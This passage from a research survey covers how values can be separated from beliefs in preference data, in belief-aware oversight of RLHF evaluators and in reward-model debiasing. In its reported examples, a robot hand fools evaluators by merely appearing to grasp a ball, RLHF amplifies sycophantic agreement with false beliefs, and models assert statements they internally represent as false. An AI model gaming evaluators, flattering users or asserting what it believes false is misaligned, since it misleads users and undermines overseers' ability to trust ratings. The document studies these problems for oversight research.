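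Rawat and Rust explain how to infer servers' beliefs about their chances from such data. They set the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, restrict the beliefs to a family with few parameters, and choose the beliefs that best explain the serves. This is good evidence that beliefs can be recovered when values are known, but the method also requires players to choose well given what they believe. If a server knows the best strategy but fails to carry it out under pressure, the method will record a false belief.

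Knowing the payoff from just one option can also help a researcher recover values. Rawat and Rust give the example of an app that sells fiction in episodes. Readers can always quit, and the analysis assigns quitting a payoff of zero, with no later payoffs. This assumption makes it possible to separate how much readers enjoy an episode from how much they look forward to the next one. It is more believable than an arbitrary normalisation, but it may still be wrong. A reader who quits on a Friday night may have something better to do than one who quits on a dull commute, and a researcher using the model would then wrongly infer that Friday's episode was worse.

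### Beliefs through a proxy

For most choices that matter, nobody knows the payoffs in advance. Bets don't reveal a person's beliefs, because money may be worth more to them in one state of the world than in another. In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas avoids this problem by asking people to bet on a different event.

His example is a woman whose husband is paralysed but may recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money were worth the same to her either way, this would mean she puts his chance of recovery at 90%. But she may value money more if he recovers, because they could spend it together, so her real estimate could be much lower.

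Now suppose that her husband joins a drug trial, with a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo. She doesn't know which he got. Whether he got the drug is the proxy. It is related to his recovery, but once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no further reason to care about it. The method then has three steps:

1. Offer her bets on drug or placebo that count only if he recovers. Money has the same value to her throughout these bets, so they reveal her belief. Suppose that she puts the chance of placebo at 40% in this case.
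2. Offer her the same bets, but counting only if he stays paralysed. Suppose that she now puts the chance of placebo at two thirds.
3. Find the overall chance of recovery, R, that makes these answers consistent with the 50% she was told. The equation 0.4R + (2/3)(1 − R) = 0.5 gives R = 0.625.

By Bayes' rule, her estimate of his chance of recovery on the placebo is 0.4 × 0.625/0.5, or 50%. Since a placebo does nothing, this is what she believed before the trial. We can now use the insurance choice to infer something about her values. Given that belief, she can be indifferent only if an extra dollar is worth nine times as much to her when he recovers as when he doesn't.

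Most researchers can't arrange a drug trial, but *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* describes easier proxies. For example, researchers could tell the woman that a doctor predicts recovery, but that the doctor has a 50% chance of being a charlatan whose predictions are pure noise. The bets would then be about the doctor. The same method could measure q in the umbrella example without a fully trusted forecast. Researchers would tell the person that a prediction of rain came either from a real forecaster or from a coin toss.

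Tsakas compares proxies to instrumental variables, which economists use to estimate the effect of one thing on another when they can't run an experiment. Both methods replace an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend, though *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* says that the new assumption is untestable. It would fail if the drug had unpleasant side effects, because the woman would then care which treatment her husband got even after he recovered. The proxy method also assumes that people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, although Tsakas suggests using data from other tasks to correct for departures from it. That correction would be important in practice, because answering the questions requires reasoning backwards from an outcome to its cause.

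According to *Belief identification by proxy*, some older methods identify a person's beliefs about an event by raising the payments tied to it until they far outweigh the person's other stakes in it, which requires either enormous or hypothetical sums. Others look at what people do to make an event more or less likely, which can't work for events that have already happened.

### What an evaluator thinks they saw

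The same confusion of values and beliefs arises when people rate the behaviour of AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or compare a system's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more common. But people can rate only what they think the system did. In an early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of the ball.

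Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating each rating as a judgment of the behaviour the evaluator believed they saw. If we know the evaluator thought a robot hand had grasped a ball, their approval is evidence that they value grasping.

They describe behaviour as a list of features. Let λ(ξ) be how strongly each feature is really present in a piece of behaviour ξ, and let ε(o) be how strongly the evaluator believes each one is present after seeing an observation o. Let R be how much the evaluator values each feature. Multiplying feature by feature and adding up,

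true worth of ξ = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩ and rating of o = ⟨ε(o), R⟩.

The researcher knows λ, ε and the ratings, and has to find R.

In their simplest example, a child rates four stories for rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear | Scary | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
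| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The child's ratings of the second and fourth stories give weights of 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for moral lessons. The other two ratings then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. These four ratings are enough to predict how the child will rate any story, if no other features matter and the effects of these four add up.

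The next example replaces the child with a code reviewer who cares about security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code works. The reviewer rates four code samples. Only one contains a vulnerability, and the reviewer misses it, so the ratings carry no information about how the reviewer feels about vulnerabilities. A reward function that rewards the system for creating them fits the ratings as well as the true one does.

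Lang and Forré prove that the remaining ambiguity is always

Λ(ker E ∩ 𝒱).

Here ker E contains every change to R that would leave all the ratings the same, and 𝒱 contains the changes that prior knowledge permits. Λ converts a change to R into its effect on the true worth of each possible behaviour. So the ambiguity consists of differences in worth that wouldn't change any rating and that the researcher can't rule out in advance. In the code example, it includes any bonus or penalty for vulnerabilities.

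The ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of feature lists that the evaluator believed they saw, so evaluators don't have to understand everything. If the reviewer also sees a fifth sample and notices a vulnerability in it, the researcher can recover all four values, even though the reviewer still misses the vulnerability in the earlier sample. A false alarm would be just as informative, because the equation includes only what the reviewer believes about the sample.

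It matters that the researcher knows when the reviewer has missed a vulnerability. Suppose the reviewer values working code at 2 and a vulnerability at −5, and rates two working samples that each contain a vulnerability. They notice the first vulnerability and rate that sample −3, but miss the second and rate that sample 2. A method that ignores beliefs would average the ratings to −0.5 and infer that the reviewer values a vulnerability at −2.5, half the true size.

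Prior knowledge can replace missing ratings. Without the third story, we can't tell from the ratings what the child thinks of scariness. But if we knew that children like scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, three stories would be enough. This knowledge has to come from outside the ratings, like the assumption that nobody enjoys a heavier umbrella.

### When nobody knows the evaluator's beliefs

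Nobody has a complete list of what a real evaluator notices and believes, so Lang and Forré ask when a substitute for the true belief model would work. The substitute must "cover" the true model, meaning it can reproduce every combination of true worth and ratings that the true model could produce. If it also leaves no ambiguity, it gives the right answer.

The two conditions are in tension, because a more flexible substitute covers more possibilities but may leave more ambiguity. In one example, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and should press a button, but the evaluator watches from below and can't tell the two rows apart. If the substitute allows any reward function, a function that adds a point for pressing in a certain position and subtracts a point for pressing in the mirrored position produces the same ratings as the true one. If the substitute assumes that mirrored positions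 are equally good, the ambiguity disappears.

For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the activations of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. Their proposal has four steps:

1. Use a capable model's activations as the true features, λ.
2. Get the same model to represent what a human evaluator would believe, and use those activations as ε. One way is an instruction to think like a typical evaluator. Another is to use a less capable version from earlier in training.
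3. Train a linear probe to predict the human ratings from ε. The probe's weights are the estimate of R.
4. Apply the same weights to λ to score what the system really did.

If this worked, it would be the kind of separation that earlier sections looked for, with the evaluator's beliefs in the activations and their values in the probe's weights. Lang and Forré call the second step the most speculative. They point out that a model can imitate a person in its outputs without its activations changing to match, and that some models internally represent a statement as false while asserting it. An earlier version of a model may also have different blind spots from a person. No experiments have tested the proposal yet.

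In its main version, the theory also assumes that evaluators report exactly what their beliefs and values imply, so it treats every bad rating as the result of a false belief. A tired evaluator who sees the vulnerability but clicks the wrong button would distort the estimate of R. The result also depends on the choice of features, because somebody must decide which features are matters of fact before the method can separate values from beliefs. Lang and Forré observe that a model with a single feature called "goodness" always fits. In that model, everything the evaluator cares about counts as a belief about how much goodness is present, and R is just the number 1.

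### Predicting everything, then measuring the body

A more ambitious plan would begin by predicting everything that a person's values affect, which might include their emotional reactions, the feedback they give to others, what they call important and the situations they describe as ideal. All of this can be put into words, so a large language model could learn to predict it, and researchers would hope that it had to model the person's values to do so. They would then give the model physical measurements, such as recordings of brain activity, and isolate the part of its predictions that the measurements explain. Finally, they would check that the measurements improve the predictions and that changing the measurements changes the predictions in the expected direction.

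Every effect on the list depends on beliefs as well as values, and, as in the umbrella example, a model can predict their combined result without storing them separately. Adding more effects to the list improves the model's predictions but doesn't separate values from beliefs inside it.

The measurements could separate values from beliefs only if they tracked values alone, and the two checks don't establish this. For example, a stress signal that rose with qv, the product of belief and value, would pass both. A better check would be to give people a trusted forecast that changes q but not v. A signal for v should stay the same, but this stress signal would change.

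That check can rule out signals but can't confirm that one tracks v. A signal that doesn't change with forecasts might instead track how careful the person is. To confirm that it tracks v, researchers would have to change v alone and see whether the signal changes.

### Changing only what someone values

Experimenters can change the stakes, by making an umbrella heavier or paying someone to carry it, and the information people have, with forecasts, closed paths and drug trials. But they have no clean way to change only how much a person minds getting wet.

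The obvious ways to change a person's values change other things too. Hungry people value food more, but hunger may also make them impatient and careless, which changes γ and β. A documentary about factory farms may make viewers care more about animals, or it may only tell them what happens there. A week of getting soaked on the way home could make someone hate rain, but it would also teach them to expect it. Waiting for values to change by themselves doesn't avoid this problem, because people also learn things in the years it takes.

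The umbrella experiment succeeded without changing v because we assumed the formula β(qv − c), which specifies exactly how values, beliefs and capabilities combine. Most theorems that don't assume such a formula require an intervention on every factor. Researchers looking for values inside a trained network usually have neither the formula nor a way to intervene on values alone.

An experimenter can still vary the stakes and the information as widely as possible and treat whatever stays constant as the person's values. But habits can stay constant too. Someone who takes their umbrella because it hangs by the door will take it whatever the forecast and however heavy it is, and an experimenter using this method would conclude that they like having it with them.

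## What have these methods recovered from human preference data?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), chatbot developers usually show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, a network that scores how much people prefer an answer, and then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores. Several groups have tried to split a reward model's representation into a part that should determine the score and a part that shouldn't, and some have justified the split with theorems on hidden factors. If the first part contained only what raters want, these groups would have isolated the raters' values.

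### How a reward model learns

A reward model usually starts as a language model. It turns a prompt x and an answer y into a list of activations, and a small added layer called the reward head turns those into a score, r(x, y). Training assumes the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])).

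The log-odds of preferring y are the difference between the two scores. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

This is the softmax rule from the umbrella example with β set to 1, so the same difference in scores could mean a mild preference that raters report reliably or a strong one that they report erratically. The formula also has no term for beliefs. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, the formula doesn't determine the absolute level of the scores, because adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction.

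### Length, lists and flattery

Suppose raters always choose the more accurate answer, and the more accurate answer is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. A network that measures only length will predict 80% of the choices. Length is much easier to detect than accuracy, so the network may rely on it.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested reward models for this kind of shortcut. They rewrote answers to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness while trying to keep everything else the same, and asked people and models to compare the versions. The models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time across the five features, and more than half the time for jargon and vagueness. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

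Some of these preferences were already present to some degree in the training data. When only one of two answers had the feature, raters chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time and the one with a list 65.5% of the time. But people also liked the lists added to the rewritten answers, and the reward models' choices differed from theirs only about 15% of the time. The models may therefore have learned the preference for lists correctly.

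Length is also hard to classify, because whether it is a shortcut or part of what people want depends on the prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier attempts to remove length's influence, which lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters did want the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that some newer reward models overcorrect and penalise long answers. Someone therefore has to decide whether length is a shortcut before removing its influence.

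Flattery matters more because training the chatbot can magnify a small bias in the scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study chatbots that agree with a user's false belief. In their idealised model, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(k × r) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here r is the answer's score and k measures how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a chatbot originally agrees with users' false beliefs 30% of the time, and agreeing always scores 0.5 more than correcting the user. After training, it will agree 54% of the time with k = 2 and 76% with k = 4. Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in scores to raters who favour agreement.

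### Two blocks and an adversary

Developers can correct for shortcuts such as length or flattery if they know to look for them, but they can't list every shortcut in advance. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to separate relevant from irrelevant features without such a list. Their encoder turns the language model's activations into a relevant block of 128 numbers, z_c, and an irrelevant block of 512, z_n. The reward head takes only z_c as input.

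That restriction alone wouldn't give z_n anything to do, so a decoder has to rebuild the original activations from the two blocks together. Another small network, the adversarial head, tries to predict the raters' choices from z_n. Between this head and the encoder is a gradient reversal layer, which works as follows:

1. On the way forward, the layer passes z_n to the adversarial head unchanged.
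2. Training works out how each part of the network should change to improve the head's predictions, and changes the head accordingly.
3. On the way back to the encoder, the layer reverses the sign of the correction. The encoder therefore changes in the direction that makes the head's predictions worse.

If this works, z_n ends up with no information about which answer raters prefer. The encoder is trying to minimise

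L_pref + λ₁K_c + λ₂K_n + λ₃L_rec − λ₄L_adv.

L_pref measures errors in predicting the raters' choices from z_c, L_rec measures errors in rebuilding the activations, and L_adv measures the adversarial head's errors. K_c and K_n penalise the blocks for carrying too much information, and the λs are weights the researchers choose.

Yang and colleagues compared their model with a standard reward model and two earlier methods for making reward models more robust. The table shows how often each scored the better answer higher.

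| Test | Standard model | Better of the two earlier methods | Factored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, familiar benchmarks | 67.9% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| Maths, new benchmarks | 83.0% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Dialogue, familiar data | 70.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Dialogue, new data | 59.7% | 60.7% | 62.3% |

The gains are modest but fairly consistent, although the standard model did better on one of the two familiar maths benchmarks. Language models trained with the factored model's scores also solved slightly more maths problems than those trained with the best competing model's scores (74.0% against 72.5% on familiar benchmarks, and 89.6% against 88.5% on new ones).

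The factored model was much less sensitive to some known shortcuts. When Yang and colleagues grouped correct maths solutions by length, its average score had a standard deviation of 0.03 across the groups, compared with 0.12 and 0.09 for two methods designed to ignore length. They also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, then added it equally often to both kinds in the test data. The standard model's accuracy on familiar data fell by 11.4 percentage points and the factored model's by 1.7. This test measures sensitivity to a stock opening. Yang and colleagues call it a test of sycophancy, but the phrase doesn't agree with anything the user believes.

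They also edited maths solutions, changing only the final answers. Replacing a correct answer with a wrong one lowered the factored model's score in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the standard model. This is good evidence that the factored score depends more on the final answer than the standard score does. But the maths data contain no raters' opinions, because the researchers' source formed each pair from a correct and an incorrect solution. Since the labels are correct by construction, the experiment can't show whether the method separates what raters want from what they mistakenly believe.

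### What the theorem assumes

Yang and colleagues also prove that the relevant factors are identifiable up to an invertible transformation, which is the weaker, block-by-block standard of recovery. Their theorem supposes that an invertible mixing function combines relevant and irrelevant factors into the observed text. Environments differ only in the distribution of the irrelevant factors, and ratings depend on the relevant factors in the same way everywhere. The theorem then makes three further assumptions:

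- **Variability.** Take any set of factor combinations that can't be described using the relevant factors alone, such as "answers over 300 words". Some two environments must contain it with different probabilities.
- **Invariance.** The learned block has the same distribution in every environment.
- **Minimal sufficiency.** The true relevant factors contain everything needed to predict ratings and nothing superfluous, and the learned block also contains everything needed.

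The proof starts by supposing that the learned block depends on an irrelevant factor, such as length. Some set of the block's values would then correspond to a set of answers like "answers over 300 words". By variability, that set would be more common in one environment than another, which would contradict invariance. The learned block is therefore a function of the relevant factors alone. If that function merged two different values of the relevant factors, the merged version would still predict ratings, so the original factors would have contained information that wasn't needed to predict them. Minimal sufficiency rules this out, so the function is invertible.

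The variability assumption is much stronger than it looks. Suppose length is the only irrelevant factor, and that on some scale it is Gaussian in two environments, with a standard deviation of 1 in both and a mean of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Answers with lengths between 0 and 1 make up 34% of the answers in each, so the assumption fails. A block that stored each answer's distance from a length of 0.5 would have the same distribution in both environments, even though it contains information about length. Adding environments doesn't help if their number is finite and length varies continuously, because Lyapunov's convexity theorem implies that some set of lengths makes up exactly half of the answers in every environment.

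The theorem also doesn't describe the training procedure, which uses no environment labels and so doesn't enforce invariance. The adversarial head doesn't enforce it either. If raters' choices are correlated with length, length helps the head predict them, and gradient reversal pushes length out of the irrelevant block. The penalty on information may then remove length altogether, or the relevant block may keep it. Removing the adversarial head lowered accuracy on new maths benchmarks from 85.6% to 81.5% and raised sensitivity to length from 0.03 to 0.13, so the head helped in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

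### A stand-in for the bias

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, start from an observed stand-in for the bias, S, such as an answer's length. In their model, an invertible mixing function produces a text T from two groups of hidden factors:

T = g(Z_C, Z_S).

Z_S contains the factors that depend on S, and Z_C is the largest group that doesn't. Factors can influence one another, except that those in Z_S can't influence those in Z_C. Ng and colleagues prove that Z_C is identifiable up to an invertible transformation if S affects Z_S strongly enough. Their condition is the variability assumption with values of S in place of environments. The argument about lengths shows that two values of S can't satisfy this condition when the factors are continuous, although Ng and colleagues say that two can be enough.

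Their method trains an encoder with a penalty on any statistical dependence between the learned Z_C and S, then trains a reward model on Z_C alone. It still did reasonably well in a simulation with continuous factors and two values of S, where the true and learned versions of Z_C explained 83% of each other's variance on average.

One test with text used questions in which the user suggests an answer. The phrase "Yes, you are right." was added so that it usually accompanied the correct answer in training, and this association was weakened by varying amounts in the test data. In the worst case, the paper's model chose the correct answer 63% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. In a second test, the training data contained positive shoe reviews that mentioned colour and negative ones that mentioned size. When this pattern was changed, worst-case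 accuracy was 60% for the paper's model and 31% for the ordinary one, which did worse than guessing because it followed the misleading cue. The separation was incomplete, because a reward model trained only on Z_S still scored 53%.

The method removes a bias that someone has already identified, but it may also remove values. If S is length and thorough answers tend to be long, then thoroughness belongs to Z_S, and the reward model loses it even if raters care about it for its own sake.

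### What all raters have in common

Ng and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't require a stand-in. Each rater k has a score that is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors plus noise, and different raters may use different factors. For example, one rater's scores might depend on factors 1 to 4 and another's on factors 3 to 5, so that they share factors 3 and 4. The shared factors are identifiable as a block under four conditions:

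- The distribution of a rater's scores determines the parameters behind it.
- The texts vary in as many independent directions as there are factors.
- The raters' weights also vary in that many directions.
- The weights don't cancel one another by coincidence.

Ng and colleagues conclude that the shared block contains exactly the unbiased factors by also assuming that every rater uses all of those factors and that no spurious factor affects every rater. They acknowledge that a spurious factor shared by all raters would be indistinguishable from an unbiased one.

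This makes agreement between raters the test of what counts as a value. The method discards politeness if only some raters care about it, even though it is a value for those raters. It also keeps the effect of a false belief on the ratings if every rater holds that belief. Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a stand-in, so their experiments don't show how well this one works.

### Features that rarely come apart

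These methods also need data in which the features vary separately. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this requirement latent positivity. For every combination of prompt features a, first-answer features b and second-answer features c, it requires

0 < P(a, b, c) < 1.

If truthful answers always followed instructions and untruthful ones never did, a researcher could not tell which quality raters cared about, however many comparisons the raters made. Latent positivity rules this out by requiring that every combination of features can appear in the data. When it holds, a researcher can predict preferences between answers nobody has rated, as long as the features also capture everything that affects the ratings and nothing hidden affects both the ratings and which texts a rater sees.

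Real data may barely satisfy the requirement. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a public dataset in which each answer has scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated preferences from a reward of one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following, and trained reward models on datasets in which the two qualities were correlated to different degrees. They tested the models on new pairs with the same correlation as the training data, and on pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

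| Correlation in training | Training pairs in which the qualities conflict, if Gaussian | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on pairs like the training data hardly changes, so a developer who tested only on such pairs would miss the problem. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63. Latent positivity still holds at a correlation of 0.9, and unlimited data would in principle reveal the true weights. But only pairs where the qualities conflict show which quality matters more, and the training data contain few of them.

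The raters' own aims can make this worse. Many companies collect comparisons from users who write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialised topics and also like detailed, technical answers. An analyst who didn't know who was asking might conclude that everyone likes technical answers to such questions.

To measure the effect, the researchers used a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, on different kinds of prompts. An augmented version adds synthetic labels for what each group would have preferred on the other group's prompts. The researchers varied how often a rater's aim matched the type of prompt, told the models each rater's aim, and tested them on mismatched cases. They trained one model with gradient reversal to remove information about the rater's aim from its representation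 of the text.

When aims and prompts were unrelated, the adversarially trained model was right on 63.7% of mismatched cases and a basic model on 60.0%. When aims matched prompts 90% of the time, the figures were 58.9% and 55.9%. When they always matched, both models did little better than guessing, at 53.5% and 54.9%. The adversarial training helped only when the data contained some mismatched cases.

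Beliefs can confound preference data in the same way as aims. People who think vaccines are dangerous may ask more questions about vaccine injuries and prefer answers that confirm their fears. If nobody else asks those questions, the data don't show how someone with the same values but different beliefs would have rated the answers.

### Rubrics and reasons

Two methods presented in 2026 add information about why one answer is better. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a large language model to identify which qualities matter for a given prompt. It then generates pairs of answers that differ in one of those qualities, and pairs that differ only in other ways, which it labels as ties. This raised average accuracy on a standard test of reward models by up to 5.3%. The method relies on the language model, rather than a normative assumption by the researchers, to distinguish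 relevant features from irrelevant ones.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* uses the reasons people give for their choices, such as "avoids collisions". It treats each reason as a direction in the representation and trains the reward model to score behaviour mainly along that direction. When conditions changed, the model's reward accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of other methods. Reasons can rule out many shortcuts, but they still depend on what the rater believes, so someone who prefers a false answer will probably say they chose it because it is correct.

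### A wrong answer that passes every test

Suppose a chatbot has to answer the question "Do people use only 10% of their brains?" One answer says yes, which is false, and the other says no. The two are otherwise alike except that the false one has a slightly more confident tone. Let p be how likely a rater thinks the claim is to be true, a how much they value accuracy, and b any other pull towards the false answer. If they value each answer at a times its chance of being true, their log-odds of choosing the false answer are

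a × p − a × (1 − p) + b = a(2p − 1) + b.

At least four kinds of rater would choose it 96% of the time. The last column shows what each would do after reading a source they trust that lowers p to 0.1.

| Rater | a | p | b | Log-odds | Chooses the false answer | After reading the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed | 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 3.2 | 96% | 4% |
| Half convinced, but a stickler for accuracy | 8 | 0.7 | 0 | 3.2 | 96% | 0.2% |
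| Likes the idea of untapped potential | 0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 96% | 96% |
| Knows better, but the confident tone sways them | 4 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 96% | 96% |

The misinformed rater and the stickler want accuracy but have a false belief. The third rater values the false answer itself. The fourth wants accuracy and knows the facts, but judges badly. A reward model trained on any one of these raters' choices would learn to score the false answer 3.2 points higher.

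Suppose all the raters are misinformed. "Says that people use 10% of their brains" then passes every test that these methods apply:

- It predicts the raters' choices, so gradient reversal pushes it out of the irrelevant block.
- If a researcher edits the answer from yes to no and changes nothing else, the score falls every time. Yang and colleagues treated this response as evidence that their model had found the factor that determines the reward.
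- If raters everywhere hold the same belief, it affects ratings in the same way in every environment, so Yang and colleagues' theorem counts it as relevant.
- If every rater holds the belief, it belongs to the block that Ng and colleagues' method recovers from raters' shared factors.

Each method's result is correct by its own standard, because the false claim does cause the raters to approve. A feature is reward-relevant if changing it changes the rating, but it is a value only if the rater wants it for its own sake. A chatbot trained on the misinformed raters' approval would give them the false claim, even though they want a true answer.

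Better training may make this worse. Suppose raters want accuracy and are right about 90% of topics. A feature that tracks what raters believe will predict their choices on every topic, while one that tracks the truth will fail on the 10% they get wrong. The Bradley-Terry objective therefore favours the belief-tracking feature, and more comparisons from the same raters would only reinforce this. To address this problem, Lang and Forré propose modelling what evaluators believe.

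Reward models seem to rely on judgements of truth. *SparseRM* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find features inside an open language model that predict which answers to factual questions people should prefer. Four of the ten most predictive features concerned whether a statement was correct, including one for "untrue remarks". The dataset pairs true answers with common misconceptions, and its labels favour the true answers. If people who held the misconceptions had labelled the data, the same procedure would have selected whatever features distinguished the answers they believed.

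### Beliefs and lapses in real ratings

Raters' beliefs about the system also affect their choices. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) describe a self-driving car that can take a short route along a cliff edge or a long route far from it. Someone who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the short route, and someone who doubts it will prefer the long one, even if both care equally about speed and safety. A reward model that left out beliefs would represent this as a difference in how much the two people dislike driving near cliffs. In a study with human raters, changing what people believed about a system's abilities significantly changed their preferences.

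Some ratings may not express a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an answer on the spot or interpret the same question differently, especially when it concerns values. In two datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency was biased in particular directions, so averaging over more raters wouldn't cancel it out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much the apparent values depend on whose ratings researchers keep, though it doesn't prove that the remaining raters were right, since a person can be consistently misinformed.

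Whether a misinformed rating is an error also depends on what the developers want it for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the developers' judgements to new cases, provide evidence, or exercise authority on behalf of the public. A rater who prefers the false answer about the brain is wrong if the developers want evidence about the brain, but the same rating is accurate if they want evidence about what the public believes. If raters have authority over what the chatbot says, the developers have some reason to follow the rating even though they know the claim is false. Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate questions and choosing raters to suit each one. For example, experts might judge whether an answer is true, while a representative sample of the public judges how much offence is acceptable.

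## What has been found inside language models and models of human choice?

A reward model learns only from choices between two answers. Language models learn from varied text in which people argue, shop, plan and explain themselves, so their training data contain many more cases where values and beliefs vary independently. Several recent studies have measured how far language models keep the two separate. Most of these studies examine the model's own judgements and choices, which may differ from those of the people who wrote its training text. Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments, is more relevant to what people value.

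### Moral judgement in ratings of grammar and price

People can tell that a sentence is well formed even if it describes something terrible. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tests whether language models can too. It starts with 17 sentences about acts ranging from very immoral to very moral, such as selling counterfeit cancer medicine or donating a kidney. One set of 68 sentences contains four versions of each, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. Another set keeps the grammar correct and adds an irrelevant object at one of four price levels, such as a $25 or a $7,500 watch on a nurse's wrist. Morality therefore varies independently of grammar in the first set and of price in the second.

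One group of people rated the first set for morality and another group rated it for grammar, with 41 ratings per sentence. The correlation between the two average ratings was 0.05. When four open language models rated the same sentences, the correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.39 for Qwen2.5 72B, 0.33 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. The sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" is grammatically correct, but Qwen2.5 7B rated its grammar −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10.

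The table shows how closely the models' grammar and economic ratings followed both the quality they were supposed to measure and people's moral ratings. Prices are on a logarithmic scale.

| Model | Grammar rating and human grammar rating | Grammar rating and human moral rating | Economic rating and price | Economic rating and human moral rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
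| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

Morality influenced the models' grammar and economic ratings, but not the reverse. The models' moral ratings correlated at 0.91 to 0.99 with people's moral ratings, about 0.05 with grammar and almost zero with price. In the two closed models in the table, however, morality influenced the economic ratings but not the grammar ratings.

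Grammar and price aren't values in the sense of things an agent wants for their own sake. The price of a watch is a fact, so the economic ratings show a moral evaluation affecting an estimate of a fact. This is much like Maya's enjoyment of giving advice affecting her belief that it works. A probe trained on such a model to measure how expensive the model rates an object would partly measure how good the model rates the act.

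The economic result is weaker than the grammatical one because Cho and colleagues used retail prices as the standard instead of asking people for economic ratings. People might show some of the same influence. The models also rated the economic value of a whole sentence, so they may have rated the act as well as the watch. The researchers checked that emotional tone, unusual wording and familiar brand names don't explain the result.

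In the open models, the researchers found a direction in the activations for each quality. For morality, they averaged the activations for 48 descriptions of good acts and subtracted the average for 48 descriptions of bad ones. They then measured how far each test sentence lay along each direction. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the positions for morality and grammar peaked at 0.75 in one layer. For morality and price, the correlation was 0.37 in an early layer but −0.80 in a middle one, so the model doesn't have just one direction for everything good. The overlap also appeared in versions of the models that weren't trained on human feedback, so reward models can't be its only cause.

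The researchers then edited the activations to see whether the overlap affects the ratings. If h is an activation and v is a direction of length one, ordinary ablation replaces h with

h − (h · v)v,

which removes everything along v. An activation that lies 3 units along the moral direction then lies at 0. The researchers also tried subtracting twice as much, which moves it to −3. Only this doubled version worked reliably. In Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. It also improved the grammar ratings, and it raised the correlation between economic ratings and price from 0.20 to 0.55. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, didn't change.

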